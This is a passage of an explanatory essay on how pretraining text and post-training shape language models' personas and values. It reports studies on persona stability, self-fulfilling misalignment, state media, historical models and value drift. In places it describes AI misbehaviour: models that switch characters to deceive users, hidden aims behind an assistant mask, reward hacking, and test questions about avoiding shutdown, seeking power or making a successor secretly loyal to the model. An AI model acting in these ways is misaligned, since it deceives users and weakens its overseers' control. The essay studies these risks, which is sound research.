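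To find out whether the axis exists before post-training, the researchers took it from finished assistants and applied it to the corresponding base models, which then continued phrases such as "My job is to". When pushed towards the assistant end, the models described more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. So the assistant seems to draw on helpful people that the base model could already portray. The main differences between roles also looked nearly identical in one base model and its assistant. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers gave the base model text that the assistant had written, which may explain some of the similarity. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that base models represent emotion as well as assistants do, and presents this as support for the persona selection model, but the finding shows only that these representations existed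 before post-training.

The assistant may hold human values, but its character is not very stable, and the model can shift to playing a different character. In long conversations with emotionally vulnerable users, or about the nature of AI, the models moved away from the assistant end of the axis. They were then more likely to answer harmful requests. The role also mattered, since the models gave more harmful answers as demons than as angels, although both were about equally far from the assistant. When Lu and colleagues stopped two of the models from moving too far along the axis, harmful answers to prompts designed to change their persona fell by nearly 60%, with no loss of ability on the tests they used. They conclude that post-training only "loosely tethers" a model to its persona.

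### Aims that belong to no character

Selecting a good character is enough only if the character determines what the model does. A popular drawing shows the language model as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction, holding up a smiling mask. The RLHF Book traces the image to December 2022. On this view, the mask is the assistant, and the model behind it may have aims of its own that nobody would recognise from human writing. At the other extreme, Marks and colleagues describe the model as a kind of operating system, which runs the assistant but has no aims of its own.

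They also discuss a possibility between these extremes, in which post-training creates a simple mechanism for switching between characters. Suppose a company trains a model to keep users talking. The model might learn to change characters until one holds the user's attention, even if none of the characters wants to keep the user talking.

A mechanism like this could deceive people even if no character is dishonest. In another of their examples, a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Training teaches the model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics, so it plays Bob whenever the subject comes up. Neither character lies, because Bob doesn't know and Alice is never asked, but the user still gets a false idea of what the model knows.

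Marks and colleagues describe a test that counts against the simplest operating-system view. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user tosses a coin to decide Claude's next task, with heads for a harmless problem about dice and tails for planning to poison a city's water. Claude had to continue the user's message rather than reply as the assistant. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, the base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal chances.

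Something like the assistant's preferences therefore affected text written in another voice. The model might have acquired those preferences itself, or it might have learned to tell stories that turn out well for the assistant. The assistant's traits might also just carry over to other characters. Apart from this effect, finished models tend to continue text outside conversations much as base models do, which makes a powerful hidden agent less likely.

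A network can learn to pursue a goal without taking on a human character. Networks that started with random weights have learned through reinforcement learning to play chess and Go better than any human, with no human games to imitate. Marks and colleagues reply that a language model has already learned to simulate people pursuing all sorts of goals, and that adapting one of these simulated people is probably easier than building a new agent from nothing. They compare this to evolution, which turned the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers. Most post-training also takes place in conversations, where imitating a helpful person is a good way to decide what to say.

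Reinforcement learning might change a model's character a great deal, as evolution can change a forelimb. A model that earns more reward when it doesn't mention the shortcuts it took might come to treat anything short of an outright lie as honest. Researchers would still find a category that looked like honesty, and the model would still call itself honest, but the category would no longer cover many of the cases people care about.

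Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning changes how much personas affect a model's behaviour. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) found that instructions to adopt a persona had less effect on models rewarded for answers that a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems, than on models trained by supervised fine-tuning or distillation (training on another model's outputs). This could mean that reinforcement learning gives the assistant a firmer character, or that the model relies less on characters altogether.

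Researchers may also be finding human-like characters because their tools are best at finding them. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that if the features a model keeps from pretraining are easier to interpret than those it learns later, interpretable features will make the persona selection model look better than it is. The autoencoder that revealed the toxic persona learned its features from activity on pretraining data. Vetter and colleagues likewise note that their method shows which existing features grow stronger or weaker but can't reveal new ones. Marks and colleagues do cite studies that found features specific to post-training, which made up less than 1% of the total in one case. But even a few such features could matter a great deal if they influence which character the model plays.

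The essay *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts that developers can select a helpful and harmless persona fairly easily. But it describes the persona theory as an incomplete account of current and future AI behaviour, and as a risky basis for the safety of superintelligent AI.

Marks and colleagues are also unsure how complete their account is. They have the impression that it predicted behaviour at least as well as before during 2025, when developers greatly increased post-training. But they expect more training to give models more opportunity to learn aims from scratch, especially in work that people have never done. For example, a model that controls hundreds of factories directly from industrial sensor readings would have few human characters to draw on.

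## What happens to a model's values when its pretraining text changes

If post-training builds an assistant out of characters from the pretraining text, then the way people write about AI should affect how the assistant behaves. People write films about murderous robots and research papers about how a powerful model might deceive its developers. Self-fulfilling misalignment is the idea that a model learns from such writing that AI systems misbehave, and then misbehaves when it plays one. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, the DeepMind researcher Alexander Turner calls this "pretty hypothetical" but thinks the mechanism is probably real. He notes that many kinds of misbehaviour in models closely match ones that people had already described online. We would also expect this match if those people were good at predicting how models would behave.

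### Stories about good and bad AI

Tice and colleagues tested the idea by training four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. Every model was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion more that included longer and better documents. One model got this text unchanged. For another, the researchers used a list of forbidden terms to remove documents about AI, which made up roughly 9% of the web text, and replaced them with more of the remaining text.

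The other two models got the unfiltered text plus about 1% invented documents in which an AI system faces a high-stakes choice. The AI does the wrong thing in one model's documents and the right thing in the other's, which also explain why it rejected the alternative. Language models wrote these documents in the style of research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts and science fiction.

The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, the model is designing its own successor and can make it either follow the developers' specification or be secretly loyal to the model's own values. In every question, the misaligned action, such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources, would be useful to an AI with almost any goal.

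Some questions came from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and the rest from a textbook. The invented documents covered only the situations in the article questions, with about 2,800 documents for each. The textbook questions therefore show whether an effect carries over to new situations.

| Text about AI | Misaligned choices on article questions | Misaligned choices on textbook questions |
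|---|---|---|
| Left as it was | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of bad AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of good AI added | 9% | 6% |

The stories of good AI had by far the largest effect, and that effect carried over fully to the textbook questions. The stories of bad AI had a small effect on the situations they described and none on the others.

Even the small effect is hard to interpret. A model that chose at random would pick the misaligned action 50% of the time. So would one that always picked the first answer, because the researchers presented each question in both orders. A score of 51% could come from an assistant that is often misaligned or from one with very little idea of what an assistant would do. The 9% score is much easier to interpret, because a model can't get that far from 50% without distinguishing the two kinds of action.

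The filtered model was trained on almost no descriptions of AI systems in high-stakes situations, yet it chose the aligned action 69% of the time on the article questions. It presumably learned to do this from writing about people, who also tend to disapprove of employees who deceive their employers. Ordinary web text about AI seems to have weakened this tendency in the unfiltered model. However, the filtering list flags 9% of web documents, probably including many that have little to do with AI, so the filtered model may have lost other relevant text too.

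All four models learned much the same moral vocabulary, so the experiment is mostly evidence about priorities rather than moral categories, and only about the priorities of one character, the AI system. A model can expect nurses to be honest and AI systems to lie, and the invented documents changed what the models expected of AI systems. It is unclear whether the documents changed the models' motivation, because the models only chose between written options. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that models this small can't do the long tasks with tools that would test how they act.

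### What survives post-training

The researchers then gave all four models the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. They also tested the models with a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. With that prompt, the unfiltered model made misaligned choices on 34% of the article questions, and the model with good stories on 9%. The pretraining text still made a difference of 25 percentage points, while post-training and the prompt together had lowered the unfiltered model's rate by only 11 points, from 45%.

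This comparison is a little unfair to post-training. Its safety examples mostly taught the models to refuse dangerous or toxic requests, while the questions were about deception and seeking power. Tice and colleagues think this mismatch explains why the model with good stories became slightly more misaligned after post-training. Examples about deception might have narrowed the gap considerably.

More surprisingly, the model with bad stories made fewer misaligned choices after post-training than the unfiltered model, both with and without the prompt. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training has a clearer target when the model has already learned a bad behaviour well. A teacher may similarly find it easier to stop a pupil plagiarising if the pupil already knows what plagiarism is. On this explanation, the bad stories strengthened the model's concept of a scheming AI, and post-training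 then taught the assistant not to be one.

However, when Tice and colleagues added bad stories only near the end of pretraining, some of the harm survived post-training. Good stories added only in the last 1% of pretraining worked nearly as well as ten times as many spread throughout, with the post-trained models making misaligned choices 15.2% and 13.2% of the time, respectively. They don't have a clear explanation for these patterns, and they trained each model only once, so some of the differences may be chance.

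The good stories also didn't prevent emergent misalignment. So they gave the assistant a better starting character, but later training could still make it worse.

### Is pretraining a minority influence?

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems come to pursue aims their developers never intended. Some critics told the group that publishing such stories could help make them come true. The group's reply, *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, argues that pretraining is only "a minority influence" on a model's alignment. The essay predates the experiment by Tice and colleagues.

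Its best evidence is how assistants behave. Claude doesn't act like the Terminator. It seems to share an interest in altruism and animal rights with Anthropic, which trains it, though most people who write online care less about either. Even behaviour that developers don't want, such as sycophancy, comes more often from what post-training rewarded than from pretraining. The weak match between sycophancy in base models and in released models supports this.

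These examples are persuasive evidence that post-training can change a model's priorities, but not that it can create new categories of value. Pretraining text contains a great deal about animal suffering, factory farms and vegetarianism, and Claude could hardly have learned what animal rights are from a comparatively small amount of post-training. Post-training seems to have given much higher priority to a concern Claude had already inherited.

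The essay also describes an experiment at Anthropic in which researchers trained Claude on fake articles about itself. Some articles described Claude as constantly "reward hacking", or cheating to get a high score, and others as never doing so. The articles describing constant cheating made Claude cheat more. Every form of post-training that addressed its behaviour greatly reduced the cheating, although a slight increase remained in one condition.

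This is compatible with the results of Tice and colleagues because the two experiments used different post-training. Anthropic's dealt with the relevant behaviour and removed most of the effect. A large effect survived in the experiment by Tice and colleagues, where post-training mostly dealt with other things. Pretraining text may therefore matter most in situations that post-training doesn't cover. A reader commenting on the essay similarly suggests that a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on characters it learned in pretraining. The reader thinks chatbots that encourage people's delusions may be imitating manipulative flatterers such as Iago. That is possible, but post-training that rewards agreement would also explain this behaviour.

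The AI Futures Project expects post-training to matter more over time, because developers are using a growing share of their computing power for it. The group cites an analysis suggesting that reasoning training would grow from 1–10% of total computing power to 50% by 2026. It says it knows of no formal argument linking a share of computing power to a share of a model's values. The late good stories give reason to doubt any simple link, since they made up less than 0.1% of the pretraining text. But if so little text can have a large effect, a short period of post-training can too.

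The essay's claim that any one scenario is "a drop in the ocean" is better supported, because Tice and colleagues added about 7.5 million invented documents to get their main results. The essay also points out that self-fulfilling misalignment would be good news in one way, because developers could give a model a million stories about AI systems that behave well. Tice and colleagues later did much the same, and it worked better than removing stories about AI systems that behave badly.

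So the essay is probably right that frightening stories about AI are not a major danger, at least when developers train against the behaviour in them. But a difference of 25 points after identical post-training is too large to call "a minority influence". The effect could be smaller in leading models, because much of their post-training is now reinforcement learning, which Tice and colleagues did not use. Some reward models also keep their base models' value differences through identical later training, which is another sign that such effects can last.

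### News that the Chinese state coordinates

Governments have long influenced what people can read, and some of the resulting text ends up in training data. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues studied how this affects what models write about governments. They first searched CulturaX, a large public set of training text, for wording from Chinese state-coordinated media. They found matches in 3.1 million Chinese-language documents, or 1.64% of the total, about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the proportion was as high as 24%.

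*The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (Princeton SPIA, 2026) reports the results of giving Llama 2 additional pretraining on news scripted by the Chinese state. After only 6,400 documents, its answers to questions in Chinese about China's leaders and institutions were more favourable than the original model's nearly 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. The scripted news had more effect than other Chinese text, so the cause wasn't just more training in Chinese. The effect also spread to other languages, especially those with writing systems similar to Chinese.

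The researchers couldn't change the training text of commercial models, so they asked these models the same questions in Chinese and in English. In a blinded evaluation, nine annotators rated the Chinese answer as more favourable in 75.3% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, the less free a country's press was, the more favourable models were to its government when answering in its main language. These results are consistent with the experiment on Llama 2, but they are correlations. People who write in Chinese may differ from people who write in English in ways unrelated to state media, and post-training may also differ between languages.

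A model can give more favourable answers about a government without its values having changed. Suppose many of the added articles describe a ministry that has built rural hospitals. The model might then praise the ministry for the same reasons it would praise one in Sweden. Its categories and priorities would be the same as before, but it would have different beliefs about who deserves praise. To find out whether its priorities had changed, researchers could ask about something the articles never mention, such as whether a newspaper in an invented country should publish a true report that might cause riots. They would need another test for motivation, such as having the model edit that newspaper and decide what to print.

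Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, says that language models "separate the message from the messenger". Someone who reads praise of a minister in a state newspaper can take the source into account, but usually can't when the same praise comes from a chatbot. The model might learn that such praise is typical of official news and use it only when imitating official news. The experiment on Llama 2 suggests that official news also has some influence on the model's other answers.

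### Models trained only on old text

The experiments so far change how a model's pretraining text describes AI systems or governments. A model trained only on text from before a certain year also has different evidence about how people judge each other. One of the largest such models is talkie-1930, which has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. In *Introducing talkie*, its developers ask how much of what researchers know about language models is about human culture in general and how much is about the web.

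Asking a modern model to write as if it were 1910 doesn't work very well, though it takes much less computing than pretraining a model on period text. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) found that a modern model didn't match the style of the period even when they gave it examples of period prose. Fine-tuning made its writing good enough to fool an automated judge, but people could still tell it from real period prose. They tentatively conclude that simulating historical perspectives reliably may require pretraining on period text. Style isn't the same as values, but this is some evidence that a modern model can't simply set aside what it has learned from later writing.

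The best measurement of a historical model's values comes from *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026), which found that talking to talkie-1930 made people less inclined to think that morality has declined. To test this, the researchers needed the model's views on 12 contested subjects, including contraception, the death penalty, interracial marriage and women in high political office. They gave talkie-1930 and GPT-5.5 unfinished sentences, such as one about a married woman who takes a paid job although her husband can support the household. Each model supplied a one-word verdict and then a reason.

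The two models gave opposing answers on ten of the 12 subjects. In the answers the researchers selected, talkie-1930 described spanking a misbehaving child as justifiable because it prevents worse behaviour. It described interracial marriage as "unsuccessful", on the grounds that racial differences are "hostile to harmony in marriage". Many people still value good behaviour and harmony in marriage, so these reasons rely on familiar moral categories. The model differs in which acts it applies those categories to and how much importance it gives them.

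Some of the 240 participants noticed something similar when they questioned talkie-1930 about equality. Its answers supported equality in general but included judgments about particular groups that seemed inconsistent with it. The model may have learned the word from writers who applied it mostly within their own group.

Ten out of 12 overstates how much the models disagree overall, because the researchers chose subjects on which people's opinions differ or have changed. GPT-5.5 avoided taking a side in 94 of its first 300 answers, so the researchers made it choose one. When asked repeatedly about spanking and euthanasia, talkie-1930 sometimes took one side and sometimes the other.

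Yakura and colleagues compared talkie-1930's verdicts with the oldest available Gallup polls for eight of the subjects. The model agreed with the majority on five, compared with an average of four by chance. The polls date from the mid-1930s to the 1960s, so public opinion may have changed after the model's training text was written. Literate people with access to publishers also wrote far more of the surviving text than everyone else. The model's values are therefore better evidence of what people printed before 1931 than of what most people thought.

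GPT-5.5 differs from talkie-1930 in size and post-training as well as in the age of its text, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the text. The developers' page, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, offers a much better comparison for talkie-1930, a second model with the same design and amount of training compute that learned from modern text. Yakura and colleagues suggest using this pair in future work. If the modern model's answers agreed with GPT-5.5's on the same subjects, the text would be the obvious explanation.

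With smaller models, it is unclear whether reproducing a prejudice amounts to having one. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on Polish text from before 1918. When the researchers gave two of them the period phrase for "the Jewish question in Galicia", both continued it as a newspaper column. The smaller model produced the stock figure of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness, and the larger one invented population statistics. Given the news opening "We are informed from Warsaw that", the larger model wrote a birth notice that mentioned no ethnic group.

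The researchers rightly conclude only that a prompt can bring out the antisemitic writing. A modern base model might produce a similar column from the same words. But a modern model has also learned from a century of writing that condemns the phrase for treating a people's presence as a problem to be solved, whereas the Polish models learned that framing without most of the criticism.

Post-training is a particular problem for these models, because developers usually base it on modern examples. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Language Model from 1913* that such training inevitably brings in modern attitudes and habits. They therefore built their example answers only from words in particular passages published before 1913, plus common function words such as "the". The developers of talkie-1930 used old etiquette manuals and encyclopedias, but also had a language model judge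 its answers. Talkie-1930 can correctly name the American president in 1936, so some later information evidently got into its training. Leaks like this should make a historical model's values look more modern, so they are unlikely to explain its disagreements with GPT-5.5.

Luo and colleagues mainly tested their model's knowledge of events before 1913 and its surprise at later ones, not its values. They also describe Ranke-4B, a family of models that economic historians trained on 80 billion tokens with cutoff years from 1913 to 1946. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth recount a workshop on this kind of work in Zurich, where Ranke-4B originated. A family with several cutoffs is especially useful for studying values because researchers could ask each model the same question, such as whether it is glorious to die in battle, and see whether the answer changes once the text includes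 the First World War.

Historical models could also help test whether a value is made of an inherited concept. The word "sexism" came into use in the 1960s, so talkie-1930's training text should not contain it, although that text certainly describes men who refused to hire women and women who objected. Researchers could give the model a few examples of sexist and merely rude behaviour and ask it to classify new ones. Its modern twin would take the same test to show whether a model of that size can do the task at all. If talkie-1930 did nearly as well as its twin, older concepts such as fairness and contempt would seem to be enough to build the newer one. If it kept classifying sexist behaviour as merely rude, that would be some evidence that a model has to inherit the concept from people who already use it.

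## How later training shifts the values a model starts with

Pretraining leaves a model with a probability for every possible answer to a question, and post-training changes these probabilities. A little training can make some answers likely while hardly changing the probability of others, depending partly on the probabilities the model starts with. For one common kind of post-training, a short formula describes this dependence.

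### What a reward can change

Reward-based post-training (reinforcement learning) makes a model's own high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually also penalise the model for moving far from its starting point, because otherwise it might lose its fluency or learn to exploit flaws in the scoring. Christian and colleagues give the formula for the model that best balances the reward against the penalty:

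$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_x}\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\;\exp\big(\beta\, r(x,y)\big)$$

$\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the starting model gives answer $y$ to question $x$, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward for that answer. A larger $\beta$ means the reward counts for more and the penalty for less. $Z_x$ makes the new probabilities add up to 1, so the new probability of an answer is proportional to the old one times $\exp(\beta r)$.

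Suppose someone asks a model to name the greatest thing in the world in one word. The starting model outputs "love" with probability 0.6, "freedom" with probability 0.3 and "obedience" with probability one in a million, and other words share the rest. "Freedom" is half as likely as "love", so it needs a reward advantage (times $\beta$) of $\ln 2$, or 0.69, to catch up. "Obedience" is 600,000 times less likely than "love", so it needs $\ln 600{,}000$, or 13.3.

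A reward can therefore reorder two values that a model already mentions much more easily than it can introduce one that the model almost never mentions. A large enough reward could still introduce the rare value under the formula, since 13.3 is only about 19 times 0.69, but the formula describes the ideal result of training. In practice, training can reward only the answers a model produces, so a model that says "obedience" once in a million attempts will probably never be rewarded for it.

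Supervised fine-tuning avoids this problem because it can supply the rare answer directly. If a developer writes examples in which the assistant answers "obedience", training on them makes that answer more likely, even if the model would never have produced it on its own. Once "obedience" reaches a probability of 0.05, it needs an advantage of only 2.5 to match "love" at 0.6. Developers usually do supervised fine-tuning first, so the "base" probabilities in the formula often already include its effects.

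In a toy task from *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded models only for producing one exact film quote, about life being like a box of chocolates. A model that produced the quote 3.5% of the time before this training produced it 99.9% of the time afterward. One that started at 0.5% reached only 10%, and one that never produced it in 10,000 attempts still never did after training. When the researchers first fine-tuned that last model on examples that included the quote, it started reinforcement learning at 43% and reached 100%.

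A finely graded reward can partly make up for a low starting probability. When Clay and colleagues gave credit for near misses, the model that started at 0.5% produced the quote almost half the time. On a competition maths problem, another model's success rate rose from 4% to 92% with credit for each correct step, but only to 10% when just the final answer counted. These tasks didn't involve values, but reward models also give graded scores, so a developer could perhaps move a model's advice in small steps, from "take the job abroad" to "take it, but fly home every month" and eventually to "stay with your father", even if the model would hardly ever have given the last answer before this training.

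### Love and freedom

The formula treats the reward as separate from the starting model, but developers usually build a reward model from a language model. Christian and colleagues found that the reward model keeps some of that language model's leanings. They studied ten leading reward models, some built on Llama and some on Gemma. They had each one score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to 54 versions of a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", half of which asked about the worst thing instead.

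They then compared how the reward models ranked two sets of words from psychology. Agency words, such as "freedom" and "success", concern a person's own goals, and communion words, such as "love" and "family", concern relationships. Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing. The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect.

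The Llama-based models' highest-scoring answers still included more communion words, such as "love", than agency words, such as "freedom". On average, their top ten included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, compared with 5 and 0 for the Gemma-based models.

To find the source of the difference, Christian and colleagues used the formula in reverse. Any two models can be treated as the "before" and "after" of some training, and the implied reward for an answer can be calculated from the change in its log probability. They calculated the reward that would turn a small Gemma assistant into a small Llama one, ignoring words that neither was likely to say. "Freedom" would receive the highest reward and, apart from a formatting symbol, "Love" the lowest. "Freedom" also received a higher reward than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama assistants, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion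 weights, and the gap generally grew with model size.

The difference probably began in pretraining, though not necessarily because of the pretraining text. All of these models had been through their companies' post-training, which could have caused the difference, but the pretrained versions of the two small models showed the same pattern in the probabilities they assigned to agency and communion words.

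The researchers also trained reward models to see how much preference data would remove the difference. With 77,000 comparisons between answers, the gap narrowed at first but stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training. Closing most of the gap between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 comparisons. Reward models built on Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, leaned even more towards communion than Gemma's, and 100,000 comparisons did not close their gap with either Llama's or Gemma's. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons. But that team's method is designed to preserve the original model's ability to write, and may have preserved its leanings too.

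So a base model can influence an assistant through both parts of the formula. It supplies the starting probabilities and, if the developer builds the reward model from the same family, some of the reward. It is less clear how much this affects the advice people get. A preference for "freedom" as a one-word answer might make a model more likely to tell a woman to take a job abroad, or the preference might disappear once she mentions that her father is ill.

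Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, found a similar pattern in cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". They took two pretrained models, OLMo and T5, and fine-tuned each on its own instruction data and on the other's. Across 32 biases, models with the same pretraining resembled each other more than models with the same fine-tuning data did. On a scale where 1 means perfectly distinct groups and 0 means no grouping, sorting the models by pretraining scored 0.10 and sorting them by fine-tuning data scored 0.03, so pretraining still left a great deal unexplained. Some of the biases were close to zero until fine-tuning brought them out, so the models may have inherited a tendency to acquire certain biases.

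### How quickly stances change

Tests on single topics suggest a different conclusion. Bhatia and colleagues repeatedly tested a model's stances on topics such as immigration throughout post-training. They use two numbers to describe value drift, the change in a model's expressed values as training continues.

Drift magnitude is the change in the average probability of a stance. If $v_t(T)_s$ is the probability of stance $s$ on topic $T$ at point $t$ in training, then

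$$\text{drift magnitude} = v_{t'}(T)_s - v_t(T)_s$$

Drift time is the fraction of the training steps that a stance takes to get within the margin of error of its highest or lowest probability:

$$\text{drift time} = \frac{\text{steps until the peak or low point}}{\text{total steps}}$$

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a small Llama base model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and a chatbot. The probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, and the change was more or less complete after 9% of the training (a drift time of 0.09). When they used Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, the probability of a neutral answer rose by only 0.01, but that of a supportive answer rose by 0.15.

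About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, while 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive. The datasets' creators wanted to teach models to follow instructions and probably gave little thought to immigration. The WildChat models became more neutral on every topic, so they may have learned a general habit of avoiding controversy rather than a view on any of them.

Bhatia and colleagues then applied preference optimisation with standard datasets and reported that it changed these stances little or not at all. Their figures are less uniform. On abortion, none of the three methods they tried moved any stance by more than 0.13, but on climate change one method raised support by 0.27, more than Alpaca had raised support for immigration.

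The researchers attribute the generally small effects to the data. In standard datasets, the preferred and rejected answers tend to express similar values and differ mainly in style or length. So the researchers had a model write one supporting and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts, then trained models to prefer one side. Direct preference optimisation, which learns from the pairs without a separate reward model, raised support for immigration by 0.53 when support was preferred. When opposition was preferred, it moved the model only part of the way towards opposition. Proximal policy optimisation, which uses a reward model and explicitly penalises moving away from the starting point, changed support by at most 0.02, though a weaker penalty allowed more change.

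This roughly matches the formula. If two answers express the same values, they get similar rewards for those values, so the ratio of supportive to opposing answers stays about the same. A consistent difference in reward can change that ratio quickly, unless the penalty is strong.

### Amplifying a preference and removing it

Post-training data usually contains a mixture of opinions, and Liu and colleagues found that models trained on such a mixture tend to exaggerate the more common opinion. They fine-tuned three base models on answers to American poll questions, varying the share $p$ of answers that matched the majority view of one group, such as Democrats, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. When $p$ is above 0.5, the amplification score is the trained model's rate of agreement with that group minus $p$. For example, if 70% of the training answers match the Democratic view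 and the trained model's answers match it 85% of the time, the score is 0.15.

All three models amplified the imbalance on reworded versions of questions from training, with each of the five training sequences the researchers used. The pattern remained when the researchers used the full probabilities instead of only each model's most likely answer. When the models reasoned before answering, their agreement came much closer to the actual mixture.

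The preference also spread to questions that the training hadn't covered, though less strongly. To extend it to a new question, a model presumably has to have learned from its pretraining text which opinions people tend to hold together. The persona selection model would easily explain this spread, because on that account the training suggests that the assistant is a Democrat and the language model infers the assistant's other opinions from that. It might also explain the amplification, because one character would usually take a side more consistently than a group of people with differing views.

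Liu and colleagues next tried to remove preferences they had created. They started with eleven versions of a Llama model, whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99, and trained each further on different mixtures of data.

| Further training | What it took to reach equal agreement with both parties |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | A roughly balanced mixture (40% to 60%), whatever the starting preference |
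| Direct preference optimisation | A clear majority of opposing answers if the starting preference was extreme |
| Sequences that included group relative policy optimisation | For some starting preferences, no mixture worked |

Group relative policy optimisation has a model write several answers to the same question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. If a model gives the Republican answer every time, all its answers score the same and it has nothing to learn from. The same problem arose in the film quote experiment. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't depend on the model's own answers, so it can remove a preference much more reliably, but it was also among the methods that amplified imbalances most.

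### Losing compassion for animals

A model can also lose a value through further training that isn't about that value. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started with a Llama model that had received extra training on 3,000 invented documents encouraging compassion for animals. They fine-tuned one copy on 5,000 general requests with helpful answers and another on 5,000 coding tasks, then tested how well each took animals' interests into account. The model they started with scored 60.2%. The copy trained on helpful answers scored 35.7%, and the copy trained on coding scored 65.2%, which was not a statistically reliable improvement.

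In one question, a farmer asks about culling the wild horses that are trampling his land. The helpfulness-trained copy discussed permits and the cost of shooting from the air, and scored 0%. The coding-trained copy scored 100%. It also recommended culling as the quickest solution, but mentioned that killing the horses humanely is difficult and suggested fertility control and rehoming.

Seawell and colleagues suggest that helpfulness training interferes with compassion because both draw on similar parts of the model, whereas coding mostly uses others. They didn't measure this overlap. A simpler possible explanation is that the helpfulness data, which contained typos and badly written answers, made the model worse at answering in general. The copy trained on it scored 22% on the test's control questions, against 56% for the original model and 78% for the coding copy.

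A second test, of general moral reasoning, adds to the doubt. The coding copy led the helpfulness copy by 25.5 points in one run on 67 English questions, but by only 2.8 in another run on the English questions.

Training on coding also stopped preserving compassion when the researchers used reinforcement learning instead of supervised fine-tuning. The coding-trained model then scored 30.3% and the helpfulness-trained one 15.4%. The two were trained with different reward models, so the gap may not be due to the type of task. Still, the experiment establishes fairly well that ordinary post-training can sharply reduce how often a model brings up a concern it recently learned.

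The model may still have the concept of compassion. It may know that shooting horses from the air can make them suffer, but have learned that people who ask for practical help want a short, practical answer. Researchers could check by asking it directly which option would be kindest to the horses. If it answered well, training would have lowered the priority of compassion without removing the concept.

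### Do models revert to their pretraining?

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) make the strongest claim for the lasting influence of pretraining in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They argue that models are "elastic", in that post-training stretches them away from what they learned in pretraining and further training lets them spring back.

Ji and colleagues treat a model as a compressed copy of all its training data. A model has limited capacity, so it must represent some of the old data less well when it learns new data. They derive that the model loses its fit to each dataset at a rate inversely proportional to the dataset's size. If the pretraining data is 10,000 times larger than the alignment data, the model's fit to the alignment data should deteriorate about 10,000 times faster. The derivation assumes that a model fits all its data together, but developers train on one dataset after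 another and leave alignment until late.

In one experiment, researchers trained small Llama and Gemma models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with the most safety training lost their safety fastest at first, and the decline then slowed near the original level. The researchers found the same pattern with positive and negative film reviews. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining. Training on unsafe answers teaches a model to be unsafe, so a fall in safety alone is not evidence that models tend to return to their original behavior. The slowdown near the original level is better evidence of that tendency.

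Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that models revert from harmful training as well as from safety training. Models that had become broadly misaligned after training on bad answers returned to normal after a few steps on good ones. So if models do tend to revert, they move away from whatever narrow training they had most recently, including training in bad behaviour. They also reverted faster from safety training when the examples were all alike than when they were varied.

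Safety also declined when the researchers trained the models further on ordinary instructions unrelated to safety. This looks like better evidence of reversion, but they had used the same instructions to prepare the models before the safety training, so the models may have been returning to that earlier fine-tuning rather than to pretraining.

A model trained back to its earlier behavior can also keep traces of the training that was reversed. Huang and colleagues trained models to be safe, trained them back to their original level of safety, then repeated the safety training. Models that had received more safety training the first time relearned it faster. Liu and colleagues found similar traces in political preferences. After three stages of training, more fine-tuning on Republican answers flipped 83% of the Democratic answers from models that had gone from Republican to Democratic, compared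 with 28% for models that had been Democratic throughout. After two stages, the difference was much smaller (37% against 26%). So two models that give the same answers can respond very differently to further training.

Large-scale training provides evidence against the idea that models generally revert towards their pretrained values. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their models after post-training on 1.9 million harmless conversations and found that misalignment stayed at roughly the same level. Their post-training was far larger and more varied than the safety training in the experiments on reversion, which may be why its effects lasted.

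### Which values move

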